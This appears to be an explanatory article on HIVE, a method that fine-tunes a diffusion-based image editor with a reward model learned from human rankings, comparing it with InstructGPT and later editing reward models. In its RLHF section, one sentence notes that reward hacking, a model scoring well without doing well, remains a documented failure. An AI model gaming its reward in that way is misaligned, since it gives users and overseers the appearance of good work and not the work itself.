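# HIVE: training an instruction-based image editor on human preferences (Salesforce Research, 2023)

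## Instruction-based image editing and the case for human feedback

HIVE, short for Harnessing Human Feedback for Instructional Visual Editing, is a method for training an image editor that follows written commands. A user supplies a photograph and a command such as "change the plant color to blue", and the editor should return the same photograph with a blue plant. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *HIVE*, along with a set of models trained with it. Most of the twelve authors were at Salesforce AI Research, and the others were at Stanford and Northeastern University. They posted the paper to the preprint server arXiv on 16 March 2023, revised it on 26 March 2024, and presented it in June 2024 at CVPR, a large computer vision conference.

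The researchers first train an editor on a large synthetic dataset of before-and-after images with editing instructions. People then rank several of its outputs for the same image and instruction. The researchers use these rankings to train a reward model, a network that predicts human preference as a single number. Finally, they score the training data with the reward model and use the scores to fine-tune the editor.

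OpenAI had already used a very similar method to make language models follow instructions. The case for applying it to image editing rests on how editors of the time were trained, especially on their training data.

### How a diffusion model learns to edit

A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. To train one, researchers add a known amount of noise to an existing image and train a network to predict the noise they added. HIVE starts from Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image latent diffusion model. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced this kind of model to reduce the computation that diffusion requires. An encoder $\mathcal{E}$ compresses the image into a smaller array of numbers, called the latent. Noising and denoising happen on the latent, and a decoder turns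 the result back into pixels.

Brooks, Holynski and Efros (2022), in *InstructPix2Pix*, adapted Stable Diffusion to editing, and HIVE builds on their model. A survey of the field, *Diffusion Model-Based Image Editing* (2024), lists InstructPix2Pix as the first study to learn editing from human instructions. Each training pair consists of an original image, an edited image $\tilde{x}$ and the instruction that links them. The edited image has the latent $z=\mathcal{E}(\tilde{x})$, and its noisy version at step $t$ is

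$$z_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise and $\bar\alpha_t$ sets how much of the image survives. The network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives $z_t$, the step number and two conditions, the original image $c_I$ and the editing instruction $c_E$. Training minimises

$$L=\mathbb{E}\left[\left\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_I,c_E)\right\|_2^2\right].$$

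In the plant example, the network gets the photograph of the green plant, the instruction "change the plant color to blue" and a noised picture of the blue plant. The loss is the squared distance between the true and predicted noise. Brooks and colleagues stacked the original image's latent onto the noisy latent as extra input channels, with the weights for those channels initially set to zero. They fed in the instruction through the cross-attention layers that Stable Diffusion normally uses for captions.

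This loss is low when the network can reconstruct the edited image in the training pair, whatever that image shows. If the wall behind the plant also turned blue in the "after" picture, the loss is lower for a network that also turns the wall blue. The network receives the instruction as an input, but no term in the loss measures whether the edited image follows it.

### Guidance and its two scales

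A trained editor can still follow its conditions too weakly. The usual fix is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, proposed as a way to trade variety in the samples for quality. During training they blanked out the condition $c$ at random, so that one network learned to predict noise both with it and without it. When generating, they computed both predictions and moved along the line from the unconditional one through the conditional one. In the notation Brooks and colleagues use, with a scale $s$,

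$$\tilde\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)+s\left(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)\right).$$

At $s=1$ this is the ordinary conditional prediction, and a larger $s$ amplifies the difference the condition makes. The technique spread quickly. OpenAI's DALL-E 2, Google's Imagen and the Stable Diffusion series all adopted it, according to the textbook *Generative Models* (2026).

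An editor has two conditions, so Brooks and colleagues gave it two scales. They blanked the image alone for 5% of training examples, the instruction alone for another 5%, and both for a further 5%. The combined prediction is

$$\begin{aligned}\tilde\epsilon_\theta={}&\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing,\varnothing)\\&+s_I\left(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_I,\varnothing)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing,\varnothing)\right)\\&+s_T\left(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_I,c_E)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_I,\varnothing)\right).\end{aligned}$$

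The $s_I$ term pulls the output toward the user's photograph. The $s_T$ term isolates what the instruction adds given the photograph, which for the plant should be only the blue of the leaves. Brooks and colleagues got their best results with $s_T$ between 5 and 10 and $s_I$ between 1 and 1.5, and they retuned both for each picture.

The need for retuning suggests a problem, because the scales amplify whatever associations the network has learned, including wrong ones. If the network has associated "blue" with the wall as well as the leaves, raising $s_T$ will tend to make both bluer, and raising $s_I$ will tend to return both to their original colours. The scales let a user control how much the image changes, but give little control over where it changes.

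### Where the training pairs came from

Nobody had hundreds of thousands of photographs with matching edits and instructions, so Brooks and colleagues generated them, starting with text. They took 700 image captions from LAION-Aesthetics, a large web collection, and wrote an instruction and a new caption for each by hand. They then fine-tuned GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, on these examples and ran it on many more captions. This produced 454,445 triplets, each with an original caption, an instruction and a new caption. For the running example, a triplet might be "a potted plant by a window", "change the plant color to blue" and "a blue potted plant by a window".

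Stable Diffusion then had to generate an image for each caption. Generating them separately fails because text-to-image models don't always produce similar images from similar captions. Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022) observed in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* that adding the word "white" to "dog" often changes the dog's shape. Likewise, a separately generated image of the blue plant would probably show a different plant in a different room.

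Their technique, Prompt-to-Prompt, uses the model's cross-attention maps. A map is a table $M=\mathrm{softmax}(QK^\top/\sqrt{d})$, where $Q$ comes from the noisy image, $K$ comes from the words of the caption, and $d$ is the dimension of both. The entry $M_{ij}$ is the weight of word $j$ at image position $i$. Hertz and colleagues found that these maps largely determine the picture's layout, and do so early in the denoising. So they generated both images from the same random seed and copied the first image's maps into the second. When the second caption had an extra word, such as "blue", they copied the maps only for the words the captions shared.

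If the maps are copied at every denoising step, the second image can keep the layout so rigidly that it no longer matches its caption. In one of their examples, a requested car came out as a bicycle. Copying for fewer steps gives the new content more freedom but also lets the rest of the scene change. The right number of steps differs from edit to edit, and Brooks and colleagues could not predict it from the text, so they generated 100 pairs of images for each pair of captions, drew the fraction of steps with shared attention at random between 0.1 and 0.9, and filtered the results. They also modified the technique to copy self-attention weights, which relate parts of the image to each other.

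The filters use CLIP, an OpenAI model that maps images and texts into one space where similar meanings lie close together. A pair survived if

- the two images had a CLIP similarity of at least 0.75,
- each image matched its own caption with a similarity of at least 0.2,
- the change between the images pointed the same way as the change between the captions, again with a similarity of at least 0.2.

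Brooks and colleagues kept up to four surviving image pairs per caption pair. None of the three tests used the instruction. Zhang and colleagues object that the process "lacks explicit alignment between editing instructions and edited images", though the captions do provide an indirect check. That check works only if GPT-3 wrote a second caption that carries out the instruction, and if CLIP can pick out the relevant change from the caption's other words. *Instruct-CLIP* (Chen, Sra and Sen, 2025) gives a difficult example, in which the difference between two long, nearly identical strings of photography keywords amounts to "make it commercial". The captions also don't specify what should stay the same. If the wall turns blue along with the plant, the image still fits "a blue potted plant by a window", and the 0.75 threshold removes only pairs that differ a great deal overall.

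### Why such editors change too much

Chen and colleagues found that many pairs in the InstructPix2Pix data still had instructions that did not describe the change in the images. For example, their method relabelled one pair from "make the waves into a hurricane" to "add a lightning storm to the sky". In *SuperEdit*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) attribute the mismatch to the image generator, which often changes regions that needed no editing when matching the second caption. An editor trained on such pairs learns to make several changes when asked for one.

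Brooks and colleagues reported the resulting faults in their own editor, including excessive changes to the image and occasional failures to isolate the object named in the instruction. They also found that training without CLIP filtering made the outputs less consistent with the input image, which is fairly direct evidence that the quality of the training pairs affects how well an editor preserves the input.

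Chen and colleagues later found further evidence by rewriting the mismatched instructions to fit the images and fine-tuning InstructPix2Pix on the result. On MagicBrush, a benchmark of manually annotated edits, the similarity between the editor's output and the reference edit rose from 0.645 to 0.782, measured with the image model DINOv2. When they kept the old instructions and added only their new training loss, it reached 0.671. They warn that such scores do not always match viewers' preferences, but the gap between the two variants is large. The result also suggests that human feedback was not the only possible remedy, since correcting the instructions addresses the same problem in the training data.

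Using a plant example in the first figure of the HIVE paper, Zhang and colleagues report that their editor, before any human feedback, understood "change to blue" but failed to connect it with the right object. In *Rethinking Where to Edit*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) show that the problem persists in a more recent editor, which beautifies a person and moves an elephant without being asked.

### The recipe from language models

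Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, offers a way to train on a quality that people recognise easily and that no formula captures. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it at OpenAI to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They first fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers written by hired labelers. Then they showed labelers between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt and had them rank the answers. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairwise comparisons, and from these they trained a reward model $r$ by minimising, averaged over the pairs,

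$$-\log\sigma\left(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\right),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer, $y_l$ the other one, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which turns a difference in reward into a probability. The loss falls as the preferred answer's score pulls ahead.

In the last stage the model generates fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the model toward higher scores. Left alone, PPO would find answers that the reward model overrates. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty and maximised the average of

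$$r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)},$$

in which $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ the supervised model it started from. Averaged over the model's answers, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two, so this KL penalty grows as the new model drifts away from the old one. (Zhang and colleagues associate the penalty with the name "PPO-ptx". In the InstructGPT paper that name refers to a separate ingredient, a share of the original pretraining data mixed into the updates.) The penalty reduces the danger without removing it. *Reward hacking*, where a model scores well without doing well, is still among the documented failures of RLHF in a recent review, *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026).

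The results still made the recipe attractive. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, though that figure includes the benefit of the handwritten answers. They preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time to the supervised model, which was also trained on those answers, so that figure better reflects what the rankings added.

Zhang and colleagues hypothesize that instruction-based editors would benefit from human feedback in the same way, for two reasons. First, these editors had no ground-truth data on whether an edited image follows its instruction, which makes human judgement unusually valuable. Second, people tend to want only part of a picture changed, and neither InstructPix2Pix's data nor its loss reflects this preference. Brooks and colleagues had already named human feedback as an important next step.

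The analogy is imperfect, and the differences both support and weaken the hypothesis. InstructGPT's supervised stage used answers that people wrote to satisfy the prompt, whereas InstructPix2Pix learned from edited images that no person made or approved, so feedback has more to correct. Judging edits is also quick, since anyone shown four versions of the room can pick out the one where only the plant is blue. But a single score now has to reflect both how well the edit follows the instruction and how well it preserves the rest of the image, and a reward model that learns mostly the first could make over-editing worse. PPO is also poorly suited to image editing because generating each new image takes many denoising steps, and HIVE replaces it with training on a fixed dataset.

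## Building the training data and the reward model

HIVE uses its fixed dataset twice, first for supervised training and then, with reward scores attached, for fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues call the step-1 model from the first round "IP2P-Ours" because it is InstructPix2Pix trained on their own data. A bad pair can harm the editor in both rounds, but only the second round has a reward model to detect it.

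### A larger supervised dataset

Zhang and colleagues followed the InstructPix2Pix recipe but started with more human-written examples. They collected 1,000 images with captions and had three annotators each write three instructions per image, with an edited caption for every instruction. This gave them 9,000 examples for fine-tuning GPT-3, compared with the 700 that Brooks and colleagues had written. The 9,000 examples cover only 1,000 images, so variety increased less than the number of examples did.

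The fine-tuned GPT-3 then wrote five instructions and edited captions for each captioned image from LAION-Aesthetics. Many of the original captions don't describe the image, so Zhang and colleagues generated additional ones with BLIP, a model trained on images and text together. Stable Diffusion and Prompt-to-Prompt turned the captions into image pairs, as they had for InstructPix2Pix. This produced 1.17 million new training pairs, and 281,000 from InstructPix2Pix brought the total to 1.45 million.

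Most of this is more data of the same kind, with the same loose link between instruction and image, and the method still could not handle some edits. For example, Zhang and colleagues found that their finished editor could rarely "zoom in", which they attribute to the data pipeline being unable to generate image pairs for that instruction.

### Reversed instructions

The one new element is a way to make a second training pair from an existing one. Suppose a pair shows a garden and the same garden with a dog, with the instruction "add a dog". Swapping the images and changing the instruction to "remove the dog" gives another valid example without requiring a new image. Zhang and colleagues call this cycle consistency augmentation. The name comes from earlier work on translating images between two styles, where researchers train one mapping in each direction and require that applying both returns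 the original image. HIVE trains a single network on examples in both directions and adds no such requirement to its loss.

Many instructions can't be reversed from their wording alone. For example, "Change the plant color to blue" omits the old colour. To find the reversible ones, Zhang and colleagues tagged the parts of speech in every instruction with a standard language toolkit. Most instructions started with a verb, followed by objects and prepositions, so the researchers listed the verbs that have an opposite and matched instructions against templates. They found that 29.1% were reversible.

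Reversing a pair also preserves its flaws. If adding a dog darkened the lawn, the reversed pair trains the editor to lighten the lawn when it removes a dog.

### Ranking the editor's outputs

For the preference data, Zhang and colleagues assembled 3,634 pairs of an image and an instruction. They collected about 1,600 by hand and took the rest from LAION, with instructions written by GPT-3. The step-1 model produced five edits for each pair, and one annotator ranked them from best to worst. Ranking this model's outputs makes sense, since its mistakes are the ones the feedback has to correct. Zhang and colleagues report that the ranked images came from the step-1 model and that Prompt-to-Prompt made the supervised pairs, although Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EditScore*, describe the ranked images as coming only from Prompt-to-Prompt and InstructPix2Pix.

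The annotator could also flag a set of five for any of these reasons:

- all the images had changed, but none followed the instruction;
- all of them looked the same as the original;
- all the edits went beyond the scope of the instruction;
- the images contained harmful content, such as sex or violence;
- all five looked similar to each other.

Zhang and colleagues tried removing some or all of the flagged sets, and in the end trained only on unflagged sets. They then describe a pool of 1,412 sets, so apparently they kept only 39% of the original 3,634. They used 1,285 for training and the other 127 for validation.

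Zhang and colleagues take the losses as a sign that ranking edits is hard even for people. But three of the five flags describe an editor that failed in the same way five times, so the difficulty there lies with the editor. Nobody can pick out the picture in which only the plant is blue if the set doesn't contain one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that human feedback therefore doesn't help when every output is wrong in the same way.

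The filter also limited what the reward model could learn. Over-editing is one of the main faults that HIVE is meant to fix, but the filter removed the sets in which every output was over-edited. The reward model could learn to penalise over-editing only from sets in which some edits went too far and others didn't. The effect is clearer for harm. Zhang and colleagues dropped every set flagged as harmful, so the training data had no flagged example of a harmless edit ranked above a harmful one, and the reward model was not trained to penalise harm. They mention red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad outputs, as a future remedy.

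Five ranked images contain $\binom{5}{2}=10$ pairwise comparisons, so the 1,285 training sets yield about 12,850. InstructGPT, whose method HIVE copies, used many more. Ouyang and colleagues trained its reward model on 33,000 prompts with at least four ranked answers each, which gives at least 198,000 comparisons. They also found that two labelers agreed on which answer was better 72.6% of the time. HIVE has no comparable figure because only one annotator ranked each set, so readers can't tell how much of a ranking reflects one person's taste.

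### The reward model

The reward model $\mathcal{R}_\phi(\tilde{x},c)$ takes an edited image $\tilde{x}$ and the condition $c=[c_I,c_E]$, meaning the original image and the instruction, and returns one number. Zhang and colleagues built it from the parts of BLIP:

1. A vision transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and turns them into vectors, encodes the original image and then the edited one, using the same weights for both.
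2. The two results, joined together, form a joint image embedding.
3. A text encoder processes the instruction. Each of its blocks has an additional cross-attention layer, through which the words can draw on the joint image embedding. For "change the plant color to blue", the word "plant" can pick up information about the leaves before and after the edit.
4. A linear layer converts the text encoder's output into the score.

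BLIP learned from captions of single images, but an editing instruction describes the difference between two images. Zhang and colleagues recognised this gap and hypothesised that BLIP's knowledge of how words relate to pictures would still help. They tuned only the last layer of each encoder, presumably along with the new linear layer. This is a sensible precaution with so few rankings, but it leaves most of the network as it was after BLIP's training, which did not involve comparing a picture with an edited version of itself.

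Xu, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *EditHF-1M*, later tested BLIP's ordinary text-image score against human comparisons of edited images. It matched people's choice of which edit followed the instruction better 58% of the time, and their choice of which better preserved the rest of the picture 49% of the time, about chance. HIVE's reward model has the advantage of also taking the original image as input, but it probably had to learn most of its ability to judge preservation from tuning on those 12,850 comparisons.

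The training loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each item has a score and that the probability of preferring one item to another depends on the two scores:

$$P(\tilde{x}_i\succ\tilde{x}_j\mid c)=\frac{\exp \mathcal{R}_\phi(\tilde{x}_i,c)}{\exp \mathcal{R}_\phi(\tilde{x}_i,c)+\exp \mathcal{R}_\phi(\tilde{x}_j,c)}.$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, summed over all pairs in which the annotator ranked $\tilde{x}_i$ above $\tilde{x}_j$:

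$$\ell_{\mathrm{RM}}(\phi)=-\sum_{\tilde{x}_i\succ\tilde{x}_j}\log P(\tilde{x}_i\succ\tilde{x}_j\mid c).$$

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $\exp \mathcal{R}_\phi(\tilde{x}_i,c)$ gives the logistic function of the difference in scores, so the loss for each pair is the same one Ouyang and colleagues used.

Suppose the reward model scores one edit of the plant 1.3 and another 0.5. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is $1/(1+e^{-0.8})\approx 0.69$. If the annotator did prefer the first, the loss for this pair is $-\ln 0.69\approx 0.37$. If the annotator preferred the second, the loss is $-\ln 0.31\approx 1.17$, and training pushes the scores toward the opposite order.

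Each image appears in four of the ten comparisons from its set, so Zhang and colleagues put all ten into the same batch, as Ouyang and colleagues had done. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled such overlapping comparisons into one dataset, their reward model overfitted in a single pass. HIVE's reward model made ten passes over a much smaller dataset, so overfitting is a reasonable worry even with most of the weights frozen.

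The 127 validation sets could have shown how well the reward model predicts human rankings, but Zhang and colleagues do not report its accuracy on held-out rankings. Ouyang and colleagues did report this for InstructGPT, whose reward models predicted the choices of the labelers they were trained on 72.4% of the time and those of new labelers 69.6% of the time. The evidence that HIVE's reward model works is indirect and comes from the editor trained with it.

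### Scores without a common zero

The Bradley–Terry loss has a further property that matters more for HIVE than for InstructGPT. Add any number $b(c)$ to the scores of all the edits for one image and instruction. Then

$$\frac{e^{\mathcal{R}_i+b(c)}}{e^{\mathcal{R}_i+b(c)}+e^{\mathcal{R}_j+b(c)}}=\frac{e^{\mathcal{R}_i}}{e^{\mathcal{R}_i}+e^{\mathcal{R}_j}},$$

where $\mathcal{R}_i$ is short for $\mathcal{R}_\phi(\tilde{x}_i,c)$. The factor $e^{b(c)}$ cancels. If the two edits of the plant scored 6.3 and 5.5 instead of 1.3 and 0.5, the prediction would still be 69% and the loss would still be 0.37. Moreover, $b(c)$ can be different for every image and instruction, because annotators only ever compared edits made from the same image with the same instruction. The loss determines how far apart two edits of the plant should be. It doesn't determine whether a good edit of the plant should score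 higher than a bad edit of something else.

A diagram in the HIVE paper shows scores of 1.3 for "Position the helicopter above the sea" and 0.5 for "Incorporate the Tokyo Tower". No comparison in the training data directly supports the conclusion that the helicopter edit is better. HIVE relies on such conclusions in its next step, where it compares the scores of all 1.45 million training pairs with each other.

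Ouyang and colleagues noticed that shifting every reward by the same amount doesn't change their loss, so they subtracted a constant to make the answers written by labelers score zero on average. Subtracting a constant doesn't remove any differences in reward between prompts.

Zhang and colleagues discarded the sets in which annotators judged that none of the five images followed the instruction. That judgement is absolute, so it could have justified scoring all five low and supplied some of the missing information. Even without it, the network's offsets are unlikely to be arbitrary, because it shares its weights across instructions. Whether they are good enough is an empirical question that later work on larger datasets partly answers.

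### Later reward models for editing

Three later projects did this step more fully. *EditReward* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) had experts score edits from six editing models. Xu and colleagues had annotators rank the outputs of 23 editing models on three separate criteria. Alibaba's *CheckDistill* (Cai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used Google's Gemini to score edits and human preferences to filter the results.

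| Dataset | Edits judged | Judge | Criteria | Human comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIVE | 5 for each of 1,285 instructions | one annotator per set | overall preference | about 12,850 |
| EditReward | 7 for each of 9,557 instructions | one expert per edit | instruction following; visual quality | over 200,000 |
| EditHF-1M | about 23 for each of 44,300 instructions | three annotators per set | instruction following; preservation; visual quality | 29.1 million |
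| CheckDistill | about 40,000 in total | Gemini 3.0 Flash | instruction following; preservation of the edited object; preservation of the rest; visual quality | only as a filter |

The difference in size is enormous, though many of the 29.1 million comparisons overlap, since ranking 23 images produces 253 pairs. The separate criteria may matter just as much. If one edit turns both the plant and the wall blue, and another leaves the whole picture unchanged, HIVE's annotator has to rank one above the other, and the ranking doesn't record why. In EditHF-1M, the first edit would rank higher on instruction following and the second on preservation. EditReward only partly separates these criteria, because its score for instruction following also covers unrequested changes.

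Wu and colleagues found some evidence that separate criteria help. On GenAI-Bench, a public set of human comparisons, their reward model was right 64.0% of the time when each criterion had its own output module and 60.2% when the criteria shared one. They also found that annotators agreed more about instruction following than about visual quality. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.67 for instruction following and 0.60 for visual quality.

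Xu and colleagues addressed the missing zero point by collecting absolute scores as well as comparisons. Annotators rated 49,400 edits on each of the three criteria, with five people per rating, and the reward model learned from both kinds of data. Their reason, which also applies to HIVE, was that pairwise training does not give scores that can be compared across images or instructions. Cai and colleagues make a similar point about the Bradley–Terry loss.

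Yet Xu and colleagues' results suggest that the problem is less severe in practice than the algebra allows. When they left out the stage that fits the ratings directly, the model's scores still had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.82 with human ratings across the whole test set, compared with about 0.85 when they included it. The version without it may still have had some absolute information, because Xu and colleagues begin training by teaching the model five verbal quality levels, from "bad" to "excellent", and they don't mention removing that stage. It also had millions of comparisons to learn from.

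A result from Wu and colleagues also supports HIVE's decision to learn from comparisons. When they trained their model to predict the experts' scores directly, its accuracy on GenAI-Bench fell from 64.0% to 49.6%. So comparisons seem better for learning which of two edits is preferable, and ratings are useful for putting the results on a common scale.

All three projects report accuracy on held-out data, and the figures depend heavily on the test. Xu and colleagues' model agreed with people on 92% to 93% of comparisons from its own dataset, where the 23 editors range from excellent to very poor, so many choices must be easy. On GenAI-Bench it reached 68%. Wu and colleagues' best model reached 66% on the same benchmark, where they put random guessing at 26%. HIVE's five images all came from one editor, which probably made them harder to tell apart. Its reward model had a small fraction of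 the data these models had, so it is unlikely to do better than them on unfamiliar edits.

CheckDistill addresses a different weakness: general criteria don't specify what a particular edit should change and preserve. Gemini first writes a checklist from the original image and the instruction, without seeing any edits. For the plant, the list might include whether the leaves are blue and have kept their shape, and whether the wall has kept its colour. Gemini then checks every edit against the same list and gives four scores from 0 to 9. Cai and colleagues keep the largest group of edits whose scores agree with the available human preferences. They then train a smaller model to predict the scores without a checklist, because writing one for every image would be too slow during training.

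Judging an edit on each checklist item seems to matter more than having the checklist. On the MMRB2 benchmark, an untrained open model picked the better edit 55.8% of the time. Giving it the checklist raised this to 58.9%, and adding the judgements on each item raised it to 70.6%. The trained model reached 72.3% without the checklist or the judgements. It also reached 82.9% on a benchmark that Luo and colleagues built from expert rankings. Its scores have a common scale, but that scale comes from Gemini, since the human preferences are only used to check the order of edits made from the same image and instruction.

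## Fine-tuning the editor with the reward

HIVE's last step continues supervised training on the 1.45 million scored pairs. This training is offline, so it generates no new images, whereas InstructGPT's last step, PPO, is on-policy and uses fresh outputs from the model being trained for each update.

### The cost of on-policy training

An on-policy method has to run the whole denoising process before every update. Zhang and colleagues estimate that this would multiply the time for supervised fine-tuning, already more than two days, by the number of denoising steps. With the standard 1,000 steps, the same number of updates would take over five years. A fast sampler with ten steps would reduce this to about three weeks, but they knew of no earlier work that had used one to fine-tune Stable Diffusion.

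HIVE names more scalable versions of on-policy training as future work and does not conclude that the approach is impossible. Its estimate assumes that on-policy training needs as many updates as supervised training, an assumption that turned out to be too pessimistic.

### The offline solution

Let $p(\tilde{x}\mid c)$ be the step-1 model's distribution over edited images for a given photograph and instruction, and let $\rho(\tilde{x}\mid c)$ be the distribution of the editor they want. The goal is the same as in InstructGPT, a high reward with a KL penalty:

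$$J(\rho)=\mathbb{E}_c\left[\mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}\sim\rho}\left[\mathcal{R}_\phi(\tilde{x},c)\right]-\eta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\rho(\tilde{x}\mid c)\,\|\,p(\tilde{x}\mid c)\right)\right].$$

Zhang and colleagues solve this on paper. They differentiate with respect to $\rho$ and set the result to zero:

$$\mathcal{R}_\phi(\tilde{x},c)-\eta\left(\log\rho(\tilde{x}\mid c)+1-\log p(\tilde{x}\mid c)\right)=0.$$

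Rearranging, and dividing by a constant $Z(c)$ so that the probabilities sum to one, gives

$$\rho^*(\tilde{x}\mid c)=\frac{1}{Z(c)}\,p(\tilde{x}\mid c)\,\exp\left(\mathcal{R}_\phi(\tilde{x},c)/\eta\right).$$

To check that this is the maximum, substitute it back. For each condition the objective becomes $\eta\log Z(c)-\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\rho^*)$, which is largest when $\rho=\rho^*$.

So the best editor weights the step-1 model's probability for each edit by the exponential of the reward divided by $\eta$. Suppose the step-1 model produces only two edits of the plant, equally often, with rewards of 1.3 and 0.5. The best editor produces the first edit 69% of the time at $\eta=1$ and 83% of the time at $\eta=0.5$. An edit that the step-1 model never produces still has a probability of zero, however high its reward.

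### Weighting the training pairs

The formula describes a distribution, but the editor still has to learn it. An average over $\rho^*$ equals an average over $p$ in which each image counts in proportion to $\exp(\mathcal{R}_\phi/\eta)$. Zhang and colleagues treat the edited images in their training set as samples from $p$, so they can put this factor directly into the ordinary diffusion loss. The result is the weighted reward loss:

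$$\ell_{\mathrm{WR}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\exp\left(\mathcal{R}_\phi(\tilde{x},c)/\eta\right)\left\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\right\|_2^2\right].$$

With $\eta=1$, a training pair with a reward of 1.3 gets a weight of 3.67 and a pair with a reward of 0.5 gets 1.65, a ratio of 2.2. With $\eta=0.5$, the weights are 13.5 and 2.7, a ratio of 5.0. At $\eta=0.1$, the ratio would be almost 3,000, and a few high-scoring pairs would dominate training. A very large $\eta$ makes the weights nearly equal, so training is close to step 1. Zhang and colleagues do not report the value of $\eta$ they used.

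Every weight is positive, so even the worst pair still trains the editor to reproduce its edited image, only less strongly.

Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, object to this kind of loss. The argument for exponential weights applies to a model's exact log-likelihood, but the diffusion loss comes only from a bound on it. They conclude that weighting the loss is "not theoretically justified" and maximises the reward only very approximately. The objection seems weaker for a perfectly trained network, because minimising the weighted loss is then equivalent to ordinary diffusion training on samples from $\rho^*$, and ordinary training is how every diffusion model learns its distribution. A bigger problem for HIVE is the claim that its training images are samples from $p$.

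### Turning the reward into a label

HIVE's default method, the condition reward loss, starts from the same solution. Zhang and colleagues introduce a variable $R^*$ that equals 1 when a person prefers the edit, and assume that $p(R^*=1\mid\tilde{x},c)$ is proportional to $\exp(\mathcal{R}_\phi(\tilde{x},c))$. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(R^*=1\mid\tilde{x},c)=\frac{p(\tilde{x}\mid R^*=1,c)\,p(R^*=1\mid c)}{p(\tilde{x}\mid c)}.$$

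The factor $p(R^*=1\mid c)$ is the same for every edit of one photograph with one instruction, so it drops out. Substituting the rest into the formula for $\rho^*$ gives

$$\rho^*(\tilde{x}\mid c)\propto p(\tilde{x}\mid c)^{1-1/\eta}\;p(\tilde{x}\mid R^*=1,c)^{1/\eta}.$$

When $\eta=1$, the first factor disappears, and the best editor draws from the edits people prefer. An editor can learn to do this by taking the preference as an extra input during training.

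For other values of $\eta$, $\rho^*$ has the form of classifier-free guidance. A diffusion model's noise prediction is proportional to the negative gradient of the log-probability, and taking logarithms turns the exponents in $\rho^*$ into multipliers. With $w=1/\eta$, the prediction becomes $w$ times the one for preferred edits plus $1-w$ times the one for all edits. In *DPOK*, Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023) write ordinary guidance in this same form, with $w$ as the guidance scale. A weaker KL penalty therefore corresponds to stronger guidance toward preferred edits. The match is approximate because the formula for $\rho^*$ holds for clean images, while guidance combines predictions for noisy ones.

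Zhang and colleagues turn each reward into a sentence and add it to the instruction. They divide the whole training set into five equal groups by reward. A pair in the bottom 20% gets "The image quality is one out of five", and a pair in the top 20% gets "five out of five". In their conference poster, the helicopter edit has a reward of 1.3 and the label five, and the Tokyo Tower edit has a reward of 0.5 and the label one. They then train the editor with the ordinary diffusion loss, using the longer instructions. When someone uses the editor, the label is always "five out of five".

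The labels depend only on the order of the rewards, so one extreme score cannot dominate training as it can with exponential weights. Zhang and colleagues report that the technique made fine-tuning more stable. They chose it as the default because it did slightly better than weighting, and users preferred it to a version that took the raw score as input.

The top label differs from the derivation in two ways. It applies equally to every edit in the top fifth, whereas $R^*=1$ favours edits gradually more as their reward rises. The label is also part of the instruction text, so the text guidance scale $s_T$ amplifies it along with the instruction. The example commands in the HIVE repository set this scale to 7.5. Users can therefore still change the strength of the preference through $s_T$, even though $\eta$ doesn't appear in the condition reward loss.

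### Testing the assumptions

Three problems follow from how Zhang and colleagues built their data, although they don't examine them in the paper.

The derivation requires samples from the step-1 model, but the training images came from Stable Diffusion with Prompt-to-Prompt. The two sources would match only if the step-1 model had learned to reproduce its training data perfectly. Zhang and colleagues find that HIVE sometimes makes less structured changes than Prompt-to-Prompt, which suggests that the step-1 model hadn't.

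This mismatch also affects the rewards. The reward model learned from rankings of the step-1 model's outputs but then scored Prompt-to-Prompt images, which probably have different faults. It may have learned to detect the smeared backgrounds that the editor often produces, but not the neat but unrequested changes that are common in the training set.

The most serious problem is that most inputs have only one edited image. Suppose the only edit of the plant photograph has also turned the wall blue. Giving this pair a low weight doesn't show the network a better edit. Brooks and colleagues kept up to four image pairs per pair of captions, so several pairs can share an instruction, but each has its own original image. For most inputs, then, weighting can only shift emphasis from one instruction or photograph to another.

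In the exact solution, the constant $Z(c)$ cancels any offset $b(c)$ in the rewards, so it does not matter that rewards for different inputs lack a common zero. The weighted reward loss omits $Z(c)$, so the offsets still affect the weights. If Zhang and colleagues had estimated $Z(c)$ from the available edits and divided by it, every pair with no alternatives would have received a weight of exactly 1, and the loss would have gone back to that of step 1. Nearly all the effect of weighting therefore depends on comparing scores between inputs, which the rankings do not calibrate.

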